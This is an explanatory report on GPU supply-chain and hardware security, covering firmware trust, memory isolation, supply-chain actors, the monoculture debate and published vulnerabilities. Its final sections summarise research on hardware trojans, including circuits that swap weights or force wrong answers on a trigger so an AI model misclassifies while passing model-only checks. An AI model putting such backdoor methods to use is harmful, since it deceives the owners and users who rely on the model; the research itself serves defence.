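# Supply-chain and hardware security of GPUs in data centres and consumer machines

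## What does a GPU consist of, and who handles it before it reaches its owner?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor built to do many calculations at once. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images in video games. The same ability suits the arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI), and GPUs now perform most of the computation for training and running AI models in data centres. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these data-centre GPUs, and its GeForce cards run games and creative software on home computers. AMD has long competed with Nvidia in both markets.

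The hardware security of GPUs concerns attacks that alter a device's circuits and parts or exploit the way they work. Supply-chain security concerns the people and companies that handle the device between design and delivery, any of whom could alter, swap or divert it. Both came late to GPUs. In AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025), security architect Nathan Nadarajah recalls that early designers cared mainly about performance. Copy protection for high-definition films brought the first security requirements in the early 2000s. More followed when data centres began to share one GPU among several customers, and when GPUs began to hold AI models that were expensive to develop.

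### The parts an attacker could target

"GPU" can mean either a chip or the whole product built around it. The chip is a piece of silicon, and current models have tens of thousands of computing cores, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*. It works on data in its own memory, which is of two main kinds. Consumer and workstation cards use GDDR, which consists of separate memory chips soldered to the circuit board around the processor. Most data-centre GPUs use HBM, which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same sealed package as the processor. A skilled repair shop can replace the GDDR chips on a finished card, but replacing HBM means opening the package, which is hard to do outside a specialised plant. The circuit board also carries the power supply, the connectors and small storage chips for firmware, the software that starts and controls a device beneath the operating system.

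Some of a GPU's firmware is stored on the host computer's disk. Since the Turing generation of 2018, Nvidia's chips have included a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that starts the GPU and manages its resources. Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP runs firmware files that come with the driver, the privileged software through which programs on the host use the GPU. According to a note from Nvidia's developers in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, the driver is split between the host's central processor (CPU) and the GSP. An intruder on the host could try to replace the firmware files, so the card needs a way to reject forged ones.

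On the Hopper and Blackwell generations, launched in 2022 and 2024, a separate security processor, the FSP, does that job. Its start-up code is stored in read-only memory inside the chip and runs as soon as the power comes on, before the host has loaded the driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence. The driver sends the FSP the location of a first piece of firmware, along with a cryptographic hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP starts the firmware only if the signature is valid. That firmware then checks and starts the GSP's firmware. The FSP is thus the GPU's root of trust, because every later check depends on it working correctly. Attestation, in which a device reports its identity and firmware in signed form, also relies on signatures. An error in the FSP's read-only code would undermine both the firmware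 checks and attestation, and no update could replace that code.

The card also stores settings. Those listed in the Linux kernel documentation include error-correcting code (ECC), which detects or repairs changed bits in memory, and confidential computing, which keeps data secret from the machine's operator. Each setting has a value for the current session and a stored value that takes effect at later starts. If an administrator turns ECC off in the stored value, it stays off for the next user until somebody turns it on again.

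Ordinary programs have the fewest privileges. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's design separates them from one another. The driver, which runs inside the core of the host's operating system, gives each program its own memory addresses and writes the page tables that map those addresses to physical memory. A memory management unit in the GPU enforces the mapping, so one program cannot read another's data. Whoever controls the driver can read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

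In a data centre, the GPU sits in a server alongside CPUs, network adapters and a baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a small separate computer on the server board, with its own firmware, that lets administrators manage the machine remotely even when it is switched off. Nvidia's larger products extend beyond a single server. Its 2024 Blackwell system, for example, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one liquid-cooled unit. Most of the extra processors, controllers and network devices run their own firmware, so a buyer who checks only the GPUs leaves most of the machine unchecked.

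### How a GPU reaches the host's memory

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a GPU read and write the host's memory without the CPU moving each piece of data. The driver sets aside a region of that memory and gives the GPU its address. The GPU then reads or writes the region over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, while the CPU does other work. DMA is fast but dangerous, because the host's memory also holds passwords, encryption keys and the operating system.

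The main restriction is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between PCIe devices and main memory. *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025) describes how AMD's version works. When a device tries to read or write system memory, the IOMMU intercepts the request and looks up the device's domain. That domain's page tables determine whether the access is allowed and which physical location it reaches. According to Lin and colleagues, a GPU can reach all of the host's memory without an IOMMU, but with one it can reach only the driver memory assigned to it.

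The IOMMU's protection has gaps. It works on whole pages of memory, commonly 4 kilobytes each, so a device can access a secret that shares a page with a buffer it is permitted to use. The protection also depends on correct configuration. According to *IOTLB-SC* (2022), a malicious device can add its own entries to the page table before the host has activated the IOMMU, or use a PCIe feature that lets devices mark requests as already translated and so avoid the normal check. The paper traces earlier attacks of this sort to misconfiguration or software vulnerabilities, so a careful operator can prevent many of them.

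Configuring the IOMMU cannot protect the GPU's own memory. *Glider* (2014) points out that when a program directs a device to access its own memory, the request never passes through the IOMMU. A company that has loaded a valuable AI model onto a rented GPU therefore depends on the GPU's memory management unit and the driver to keep the model separate from other users of the same chip.

### From design to finished chip

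Nvidia designs its products but owns no chip factories. It contracts out fabrication, packaging, assembly and testing. Two current products illustrate the supply chain: a Rubin GPU, its newest kind for data centres, and a GeForce RTX 50 card for a home computer.

A GPU begins as a written specification. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) describes the steps that follow for chips in general. Engineers describe the circuit in a specialised programming language. Design software converts the description into a network of logic gates, and then into a physical layout of transistors and wires. During this process, the engineers also insert circuit blocks, known as IP cores, licensed from other companies. Nvidia states in its annual report that it licenses technology from third parties.

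A hidden function could therefore come from Nvidia's own engineers, from the supplier of a block, or from someone who had tampered with the design software. Levine notes that bought-in blocks are especially hard to check because the buyer has no trusted copy to compare them with. A malicious change to the circuit, whether made at this stage or in the factory, is called a hardware trojan.

The finished layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry or a contractor turns the layout into masks, the stencils used to project the circuit onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. Nvidia names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as its foundries. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, TSMC makes the Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 50 series, on its 4-nanometre process and Rubin on its 3-nanometre process. Someone at the foundry or the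 mask maker could edit a mask or alter the chemicals that set a transistor's electrical properties. Few people could do this, because it requires access to the production line and detailed knowledge of the particular chip.

The two products' supply chains diverge at packaging. TSMC packages Nvidia's data-centre GPUs using a method called CoWoS, which places the processor and its HBM side by side on a thin connecting layer, the interposer. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all supply the HBM for Rubin. According to industry estimates in The Investor (2026), SK hynix supplies roughly 60 to 70 percent of the volume and Samsung 25 to 30 percent. In November Nvidia (2026) announced that the first Rubin systems had begun to ship in volume and that it was paying for more packaging and substrate capacity.

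Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Nvidia's packaging, testing and substrate suppliers. SPIL, in Taiwan, is adding lines that make interposers, attach the tiny solder contacts, assemble the packages and test them. Amkor is expanding in Arizona and South Korea under agreements worth nearly $3 billion. KYEC tests chips, and Kinsus, Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics make substrates. Any of the packagers could in principle substitute a component or alter the wiring inside the package, and a dishonest tester could pass a chip that ought to fail. The expansion makes Nvidia less dependent on any one plant but adds sites where this could happen.

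### From chip to owner

A packaged Rubin GPU next goes onto a board and into a server or rack. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the main assemblers, and Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro sell systems under their own names. Nvidia (2026) said in May that more than 350 factories in 30 countries were working on the Vera Rubin platform. It also said that it had 150 partners in Taiwan, and that more than a million rack components from 25 factory sites come together there. An assembler could fit an extra part or load altered firmware onto the baseboard management controller (BMC). This would take far less expertise than changing a circuit at a foundry, and it would happen after the chip tests are over.

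The finished system may pass through a distributor and a systems integrator on its way to the data centre. Anyone who handles it along the way could open it, swap parts or send it to another buyer. Export controls give some traders a reason to divert systems to other buyers. Since August 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of many Nvidia chips to China and some other countries. A February 2026 licence for small numbers of H200 GPUs also requires the chips to go through an inspection in the United States before they go to the Chinese customer.

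Once the system is running, administrators can change its firmware, drivers and settings, technicians can replace parts, and customers who rent the GPUs run their own programs on them. When the operator sells the hardware, the buyer also depends on what these people did.

A GeForce card takes a shorter route, with less oversight from Nvidia. Companies called board partners buy the GPU, mount it on a circuit board with GDDR memory, add a cooler and sell the card under their own brand. In late November 2026, when the RTX 50 series was still current, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* relayed claims from a Chinese trade forum that the partners would soon receive fewer chips.

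Accounts differ on who buys the memory. According to KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics cards now also using SK Hynix GDDR7 memory*, the partners buy and install the chips, from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron, while Nvidia often selects the vendor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready but stuck in limbo* says that Nvidia stopped supplying memory with its GPUs in late 2025, and that the partners have had to find their own in a shortage. Khan (2026), in *NVIDIA Reportedly Increased GDDR6 And GDDR7 Kit Prices For Its RTX*, reported in July that Nvidia had raised its prices for memory kits, which would mean that it still sells them to at least some partners. Supply may have tightened since then. Murtaza (2026), in *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7 used in GeForce RTX*, wrote in September that Micron had reportedly stopped making the 2-gigabyte chips that RTX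 50 cards use. If the partners buy on the open market, each has to make sure that its memory chips are genuine, and scarcity makes doubtful offers more tempting.

Consumer cards also change hands more casually. A shop, a previous owner or a repairer can replace the memory, rewrite the firmware or move the chip to a different board. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Team Green* reports that photographs on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand platform, showed large stocks of unbranded RTX 5090 cards in mid-2025, when export restrictions covered China. The photographs do not show who built the cards or how the chips got there.

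### Five different problems

News reports and political arguments often run together problems that have different causes and different remedies.

- An accidental flaw is a mistake or physical weakness that nobody intended, such as a programming error in a driver. The maker can often correct it with an update, though a flaw in the silicon may last as long as the chip.
- A deliberate backdoor is a hidden way into the device, or a means of controlling it, that the maker built in or knowingly allowed. The maker's own signatures offer no protection, because the maker would sign the backdoor along with everything else.
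- Tampering by a third party is a change that someone makes without the maker's knowledge, whether in a factory, in transit or in the data centre. Comparison with the maker's original can reveal it, if a reliable original exists.
- A counterfeit is a product sold as something it is not: a fake, or an old or lesser part under a false label. It may contain nothing malicious.
- Diversion moves a legally sold chip to a buyer or country for which it was not authorised. The chip may be genuine and in perfect order.

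The categories can overlap in a single device. A diverted card may also have replacement memory, and a counterfeit may contain a malicious part. An accidental flaw and a deliberate backdoor can look identical in the circuit or the code, and then only outside evidence, such as design records or testimony, can show intent.

Counterfeits are the most clearly documented threat in the chip trade as a whole. Levine recounts that in 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors for military-grade chips with part numbers that did not exist. Vendors in China made at least 40 offers, and the office obtained bogus parts from a handful of them.

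The table lists opportunities at each stage. A company's appearance in it is no evidence that the company has misused one.

| Supply-chain stage | Possible change | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Hidden function or unintended mistake in the circuit; compromised bought-in block | Nvidia's engineers; suppliers of circuit blocks; makers of design software, or intruders in it |
| Fabrication | Edited masks; altered materials or chemical treatment | Staff at the foundry (TSMC, Samsung) or a mask maker |
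| Packaging and testing | Substituted memory or other component; altered wiring in the package; false test results | Memory makers; packagers such as TSMC, SPIL and Amkor; testers such as KYEC |
| Consumer board assembly | Counterfeit or substituted GDDR; added part; altered firmware | Board partners and their component suppliers |
| Server and rack assembly | Added part; altered firmware on the BMC or another device | Assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron; server brands; parts suppliers |
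| Distribution | Opened and altered equipment; counterfeit in place of the original; diversion | Distributors, integrators, carriers, and anyone who intercepts a shipment |
| Use | Altered firmware, driver or settings; replaced parts; exploitation of a flaw | Administrators, technicians, customers who share the machine, remote intruders |
| Resale | Replaced memory; rewritten firmware; false label; diversion | Previous owners, repair shops, traders |

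## Why does one dominant GPU family attract attackers?

An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used product can use it against many victims. Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* argued in 2024 that chips powerful enough for generative AI are a tempting target because only a few companies make them. This reasoning fits Nvidia best, but Nvidia's market share overstates how many machines a single flaw would expose, because its products share only some parts.

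### Nvidia's share of the market

Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Google and Amazon, which design their own AI processors, account for much of the rest.

In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has delivered, multiplies that number by the chip's rated peak speed, and expresses the result as an equivalent number of H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100s. The percentage is therefore a share of computing power, not of chips or revenue. It covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

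Nvidia's share may have fallen since January 2026, when Epoch AI made these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the capacity of 2 million H100s, twice the second quarter's total.

In China, Nvidia is only narrowly ahead of Huawei. The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of data-centre AI accelerators there at 34 percent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), gives shipments of 678,000 chips for Nvidia, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 for Huawei. IDC counted chips shipped in six months, so its percentages are not comparable with Epoch AI's share of capacity.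 Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 percent to the United States.

Nvidia's lead is largest in graphics cards for desktop computers. It had about 89 percent of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 9 percent for AMD and 2 percent for Intel, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*. These shares come from Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026), which counted 11.2 million cards. They cover one quarter's shipments, not the cards people already own, and leave out laptops and the graphics circuits built into ordinary processors. Jon Peddie Research's broader count, which includes both, was 72.8 million GPUs for the quarter, according to Olšan's *Drahé paměti už dopadly na výrobce GPU*.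 Olšan adds that many of the desktop cards go to AI work, so the desktop figure does not reflect consumer use alone.

### How far one flaw can reach

A flaw in one Nvidia product threatens another only if both contain the faulty part. The most widely shared part is the software on the host computer. Nvidia builds the drivers for its consumer, workstation and data-centre GPUs largely from the same code, and one driver version supports several generations of chip. Nvidia's security bulletins often list the same driver flaw for GeForce cards and data-centre GPUs.

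CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing GPU programs, also works across generations of Nvidia chips. Developers can distribute a program in an intermediate form, which the driver translates for the Nvidia chip in the machine. This compatibility helps Nvidia keep its customers, who would have to adapt and retest their programs to switch to another maker's chips. It can also save attackers work, because a malicious program may need little change to run on the next generation.

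Firmware is less uniform. Nvidia's designs have included the GSP since 2018 but the FSP only since 2022, so a mistake in the FSP's read-only code would not affect older chips.

Nvidia signs the firmware for all these products, so anyone who could misuse its signing system could make forged firmware look genuine. Using a separate key for each generation would limit what a thief could do with one stolen key, but it would help less against an intruder inside the system that uses all the keys. Thieves have stolen Nvidia signing credentials before, taking certificates for signing Windows software in 2022.

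Other features differ enough between GPUs to stop an attack on one from working on another. An attack that depends on the physical layout of GDDR memory may fail on HBM. Data-centre GPUs with HBM normally run with ECC switched on, many workstation cards leave the choice to the administrator, and most GeForce cards do not offer it. Nvidia introduced confidential computing on GPUs with Hopper and does not offer it on GeForce cards. A malicious administrator could therefore read an AI model on an older data-centre GPU but face an extra barrier on a newer one.

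| Location of the flaw | Nvidia products it could affect | Can an update remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Often several generations, both consumer and data-centre | Yes |
| CUDA software | Any machine with the affected version | Yes |
| GSP firmware | Models from 2018 onwards that use the affected firmware | Yes, usually with the driver |
| FSP read-only code | Chips that contain the same code | No |
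| Signing system | Potentially every product that trusts the affected key | Partly, if devices can learn to reject the key |
| Memory chips | Cards with similar memory and the same ECC setting | Usually not, though ECC may reduce the harm |

### What an intruder could gain

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, which is very expensive for the largest models. The owner can encrypt the weights on disk, but the GPU needs them unencrypted to run the model. Without confidential computing, an intruder who controls the driver can copy them from the GPU's memory.

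Customers' data pass through the same memory, including the questions people put to a chatbot, the documents they upload and the answers they receive. On a home computer, the GPU's memory usually holds less of value. The driver is a more valuable target there, because its privileges can help an attacker reach passwords and bank accounts through the rest of the machine.

Computing time is worth stealing too. An H100 costs about $25,000, according to Epoch AI's data. Kobi Kalif, chief executive of the security company ReasonLabs, told Axios about "cryptojacking", in which intruders use other people's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Someone with a stolen cloud password can do this without exploiting a flaw in the GPU.

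Sabotage could mean stopping a service, or damaging a model so subtly that its owner does not notice. Ofir Israel of Check Point, another security company, warned in the same article of attackers who tamper with training data. An intruder who can write to GPU memory could instead change the model's weights directly. Researchers have ruined a model's accuracy in the laboratory by changing bits in memory.

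An attacker can get most of these prizes without touching the GPU's hardware. Israel pointed out that control of the operating system or cloud infrastructure is enough to get at the data a GPU processes. Nvidia's dominance gives attackers a motive, but in 2024 Axios found few reports of successful attacks on GPUs. Its only recent example concerned Arm's Mali, a GPU design common in phones.

### The monoculture argument

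The best-known argument against relying on one dominant product was about Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Windows had become a monoculture, like a region planted with a single crop. Nearly all personal computers ran it and so shared its vulnerabilities. An attacker who found one way in could use it almost anywhere, and each infected machine could infect others.

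The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included rivals of Microsoft, published the report. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the report urged governments to accept that competition and security policy had become entangled. Geer's employer, the consultancy @Stake, fired him, saying it had not approved the report's release.

Geer (2003) developed the farming comparison later that year in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, writing that monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser. The equivalent for computers would be ever more patching and monitoring. David Aucsmith of Microsoft answered him in the same magazine in *Monocultures Are Hard to Find in Practice*. That objection has some force for GPUs, because the Nvidia chips in use differ in memory, firmware and security features.

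An attack on GPUs would also spread less easily than the Windows worms of 2003, which could travel by themselves because Windows machines accepted connections from other machines. A GPU does not accept connections from the internet, so even if many GPUs share a flaw, an attacker usually has to get a program onto the host first, and do so again at each organisation.

### Ten fleets and a one percent risk

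Suppose ten companies each run a fleet of GPUs, and each fleet has a 1 percent chance per year of suffering a flaw that puts the whole fleet out of action. If all ten use the same design, they fail together or not at all. If each uses a different design, the fleets fail independently.

| Outcome in a year | One shared design | Ten independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of fleets lost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
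| Chance of losing at least one | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance of losing two or more | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance of losing all ten | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

The average loss is the same whether ten fleets share one design and a single 1 percent chance of all being lost, or have independent designs and a separate 1 percent chance each. With independent designs, the chance that all ten survive is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 percent, so the chance of losing at least one is 9.6 percent. Diversity therefore makes small losses more common but almost eliminates the chance of losing all ten fleets.

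An individual company has little reason to care about the difference, because its own risk is 1 percent in both cases. Its customers and its government may care a great deal, because people can switch to another AI service if one fails, but not if all ten fail together. Competition among buyers will therefore not necessarily produce the diversity that would suit society.

Using different GPU designs protects a service from a general outage, but it can make a secret easier to steal. Suppose a company keeps copies of the same model on all ten fleets, and the fatal flaw lets a thief read the weights. Because one successful theft is enough, the risk of losing the secret is 1 percent if the fleets share a design and 9.6 percent if they use ten independent designs.

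### Replies to the argument

The example holds the risk at 1 percent however popular the design is, which critics of the monoculture argument can fairly question, because a dominant product attracts researchers as well as criminals. If extra scrutiny from researchers cut the shared design's risk to 0.2 percent, the average loss would fall from 0.1 fleets to 0.02, but if extra attention from attackers raised the risk to 2 percent, the average loss would double. Nobody has good enough data to say which effect is larger for GPUs. Even at 0.2 percent, though, losing all ten fleets would remain far more likely than with independent designs.

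A single maker can also fix a flaw for everyone with one update, but owners still have to install it. Israel told Axios that customers pay so much for GPUs that they cannot afford to take them offline, and that even a 2 percent loss of function is costly. A fleet that runs continuously may therefore stay vulnerable long after the maker publishes the fix.

Diversity also costs money. A company that runs two kinds of GPU has to adapt its programs to both, train its staff on both and follow two sets of security notices. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, included such costs in a broader reply, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They divided attacks into those that exploit a badly configured machine, those that exploit a flaw in the technology and those that exploit the trust one machine places in another. Uniform machines are easier to configure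 correctly, so a monoculture is a defence against configuration attacks. Using different products does little to prevent the abuse of trust, because an intruder with a valid password can log in to any of them.

Diversity clearly helps only against flaws in the technology, and Birman and Schneider argued that software can supply it automatically. Everyone runs the same product, but each copy arranges its code differently in memory, so an attack written for one copy may fail on another. Microsoft had already announced in March 2006 that it would add such code scrambling to Windows Vista, and CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer saw "total vindication" in the company's direction. The technique suits drivers and other software on the host, but it cannot rearrange the circuits of a finished GPU, so a flaw in the silicon remains the same in every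 copy of the chip.

Different designs may also fail together, because competing GPUs can come from the same foundry, use memory from the same suppliers and run under the same operating system. Suppose that half of each fleet's 1 percent risk comes from such common parts. The chance of losing all ten fleets is then about 0.5 percent, which is half of what it was with a single design but still well above zero. A buyer who adds a second brand of GPU therefore gains less protection than if the two brands failed independently.

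### A flaw that reached many clouds

In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to Nvidia GPUs. A container packages a program with the files it needs. Cloud companies often run many containers on one machine. These containers share the core of the operating system but should not be able to see one another.

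The toolkit ran a helper program with high privileges on the host whenever a container started. That program accepted some settings from the customer's container, and a malicious customer could use them to make it run their own code. The attacker would then control the host and could reach other customers' data and models on the same machine. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments were vulnerable.

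The estimate is a share of organisations' cloud environments. It does not measure how many GPUs or customers were in danger, or the number of attacks. Wiz demonstrated the escape but did not report that criminals had used it.

This case supports the monoculture argument about reach, since one piece of software made the clouds vulnerable in the same way even though they belonged to different companies and contained different generations of GPU. But the flaw was in the toolkit, not the chips, so Nvidia could fix it with a software update, which it did in version 1.17.8.

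Patching the toolkit has not always worked the first time. Wiz had reported another container escape through it in September 2024, and Nvidia had to issue a second patch because the first was incomplete. Wiz advised cloud companies not to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart. A virtual machine gives each customer a separate operating system, so it can contain an intruder who has escaped from a container. Operators can add virtual machines without switching to another brand of GPU.

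### A flaw that spared Nvidia

LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that the security firm Trail of Bits published in January 2024, affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf found that these GPUs did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so a program could read what another had left there if both ran on the same GPU.

The researchers tested the flaw on a chatbot, running a language model with 7 billion parameters on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT while a second program, belonging to a different user, collected the data it left behind. The second program obtained about 181 megabytes per question, enough to reconstruct the answers with high precision. This was a laboratory demonstration, and the attacker already needed permission to run programs on the machine.

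Four companies' separate designs had the same vulnerability, so their products were less independent than the different brands suggested. The makers also responded at different speeds, and customers had to check each maker's fixes separately. Apple had fixed the problem in its newest processors while some older devices remained vulnerable, Qualcomm had updated some of its products, and AMD planned an optional protective mode for later in the year.

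Nvidia confirmed that the flaw did not affect its GPUs. Trail of Bits suggested this was because researchers had studied memory leaks on Nvidia's chips years before, so the company already knew about the problem. If so, Nvidia's dominance made its GPUs safer in this respect by attracting researchers' attention. One case cannot show that this usually happens, and this one also gives some support to using GPUs from more than one vendor. A company with both AMD and Nvidia GPUs would have exposed only the work it ran on AMD's, though it would have exposed none if it had used Nvidia alone.

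## Has a malicious circuit ever been found in a GPU?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial GPU or any other AI chip. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) reported in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that no real hardware trojan had been found yet and that all the examples came from academia. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) called for urgent attention to trojans in AI hardware but acknowledged a lack of widely observed incidents. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied the allegation.

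The lack of reports is only weak evidence that GPUs are free of malicious circuits. Few buyers can inspect a chip's circuits, a thorough inspection destroys the chip, and a well-made trojan does nothing noticeable until someone activates it. Researchers have built their own trojans, and these experiments give some idea of what one in a GPU could do and whether anyone would notice.

### Trigger and payload

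Most hardware trojans have two parts. The trigger recognises a condition, such as a particular number on a set of wires, and the payload does the damage when that condition occurs. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, extended version of the 2013 work) describes an early example that King and colleagues built into an ordinary processor. The trigger was a specially made network packet, and the payload gave the packet's sender unlimited access to the computer's memory. Other payloads disable the chip, leak a key or shorten the chip's life. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on, which makes them simpler but easier to notice.

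Where an attacker works determines what kind of trojan is practical. An engineer at the chip designer, or at a supplier of circuit blocks, can write both parts of a trojan into the circuit's description, and the design software will place and wire them. A trojan in a supplier's block would appear in every chip that uses that block.

The design software can also add the trojan. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates this with FINN, a tool that turns a neural network into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. The compromised tool altered the last layer of the circuit but not the neural network itself, and a counter triggered the trojan. None of the checks in the design process detected the change. On a small development board, the trojan lowered the network's accuracy but barely changed its speed.

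A foundry has a harder job, because it normally receives only the finished layout. To add gates, the small circuits that perform logical operations, it would have to find empty space and run wires through a crowded chip. Becker and colleagues doubted that this was practical and pointed out that the additions would be easy to see under a microscope, so they looked for a change that a foundry could make without adding gates or wires.

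### A disputed function in an Actel chip

The closest thing to a real discovery is in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Actel sold to military and other customers. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported that the chip accepted undocumented commands through its test port. They extracted a secret key that unlocked some of these commands, and said that someone with the key could bypass the chip's protections and read or change the customer's design. They called the function a backdoor. Some press reports blamed China, but nothing in the findings showed that anyone had added the function during manufacture.

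Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied that it had designed any feature to get around the customer's security. It said the researchers had found an internal function for factory tests and failure analysis. According to the company, this function was disabled in all the devices it shipped, and on a chip that a customer had already programmed, it would work only with that customer's passcode.

Both sides thus agreed that the chip contained a privileged test function, but they disagreed about whether an outsider could use it and whether it was a deliberate backdoor. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military-grade FPGAs as evidence that the threat is practical, which overstates the case if they mean this chip. A similar dispute could easily arise over a GPU, since complex chips need test functions too.

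### Trojans with almost no extra circuitry

The change Becker and colleagues found involves dopants, the small amounts of other elements that chipmakers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Swapping one type of dopant for the other in part of a transistor can keep its output constant. An inverter, for example, is a gate that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. With the dopants changed, it always outputs a 1, although its wires and the outlines of its parts are unchanged.

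They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, which programs use to make encryption keys. The trojan fixes all but 32 bits of the generator's internal state. An attacker who knows the fixed bits has about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which takes a little over four seconds at a billion a second. Nobody could try all the possibilities for 128 random bits. The output still looks random because the generator encrypts its internal state before releasing anything, and the output passed the standard statistical tests of the US standards agency NIST.

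Each time it powers on, the generator also tests itself by processing the same input and comparing a checksum of the result with a stored value. The trojan changes the result, but an attacker can choose the bits that the trojan fixes so that the checksum still matches. To protect the generator from intruders, the design allowed no other functional test, which also prevented honest testers from examining it more closely.

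In a second experiment, the researchers changed how much power two gates in an encryption circuit used. The gates still computed the right answers, so no functional test could have detected the change, but someone who measured the chip's power use could work out the secret key.

A2, a malicious circuit that Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan presented in 2016, has an analogue trigger. Most triggers count events with digital circuits, which take up space. A2 instead uses a capacitor that gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches and slowly leaks it. In normal use the capacitor stays nearly empty. A malicious program can make the wire switch often enough to fill the capacitor. The payload then changes a stored bit, which gives the program full control of the processor.

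Yang and colleagues had a processor with this trojan manufactured, and the attack worked on the finished chip. Ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger it, because they would have to switch the right wire rapidly for long enough. The trojan is about as small as a single gate, but it adds a physical part to the chip. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing vulnerable wires so that tampering leaves visible evidence.

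These experiments show that a useful trojan can be tiny, but they also depend on detailed knowledge of the target. Becker and colleagues thought the hardest part in practice would probably be working out the design and how its maker tests it. That would be far harder for an outsider to do with a current Nvidia GPU than with an open-source processor or a random number generator that Intel had described publicly.

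### Trojans that change an AI model's answers

A trojan in an AI chip could interfere with the model without altering the processor's privileges. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evil from Within* (2023), using a commercial Xilinx AI accelerator running on an FPGA. The accelerator reads a model's weights from memory in small batches. The trojan detects the memory addresses of a few chosen weights and replaces those weights as they arrive. The copy in memory stays the same, so checking the model's files doesn't reveal the change.

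The makers of an accelerator rarely know which models it will run, so the trojan had to be programmable. An attacker would build it into the chip, wait for the chip to go into use, obtain the model and then load the substitute weights. The researchers chose a model that recognises German traffic signs and prepared the attack with 30 photographs they took of stop signs in their own city.

With 30 weights replaced, the system mistook 78.15 percent of stop signs for right-of-way signs when the stop signs carried a pattern covering 6.25 percent of the image. It recognised signs without the pattern about as well as before. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24 percent and did not slow it down. Comparing the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software could reveal that something was wrong, but not identify the trigger.

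*HAMLOCK* describes an attack split between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts the model so that up to three of its artificial neurons respond unusually strongly to a trigger, such as a red square in a picture. A small circuit in the chip detects that response and forces the wrong answer. On a chip without the circuit, the altered model still answers correctly, so testing only the model does not reveal the attack. The attack succeeded every time on several standard image collections, and the circuit took as little as 0.01 percent of the chip's area and power.

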